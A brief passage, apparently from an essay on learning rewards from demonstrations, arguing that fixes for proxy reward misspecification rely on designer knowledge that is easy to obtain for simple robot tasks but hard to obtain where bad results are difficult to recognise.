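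The repairs and the general arguments are compatible. Most of the repairs add information that the demonstrations lack. Constraining sets require someone to know that the first frames are irrelevant to the task, and training a separate reward for success requires someone to define success. The guarantee for staying close to a base policy depends on the proxy correlating with the true reward. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, such knowledge is easy to get, and the engineering view is reasonable. Where people can't easily recognise a bad result, the designer doesn't know which repair to apply or whether it has worked.
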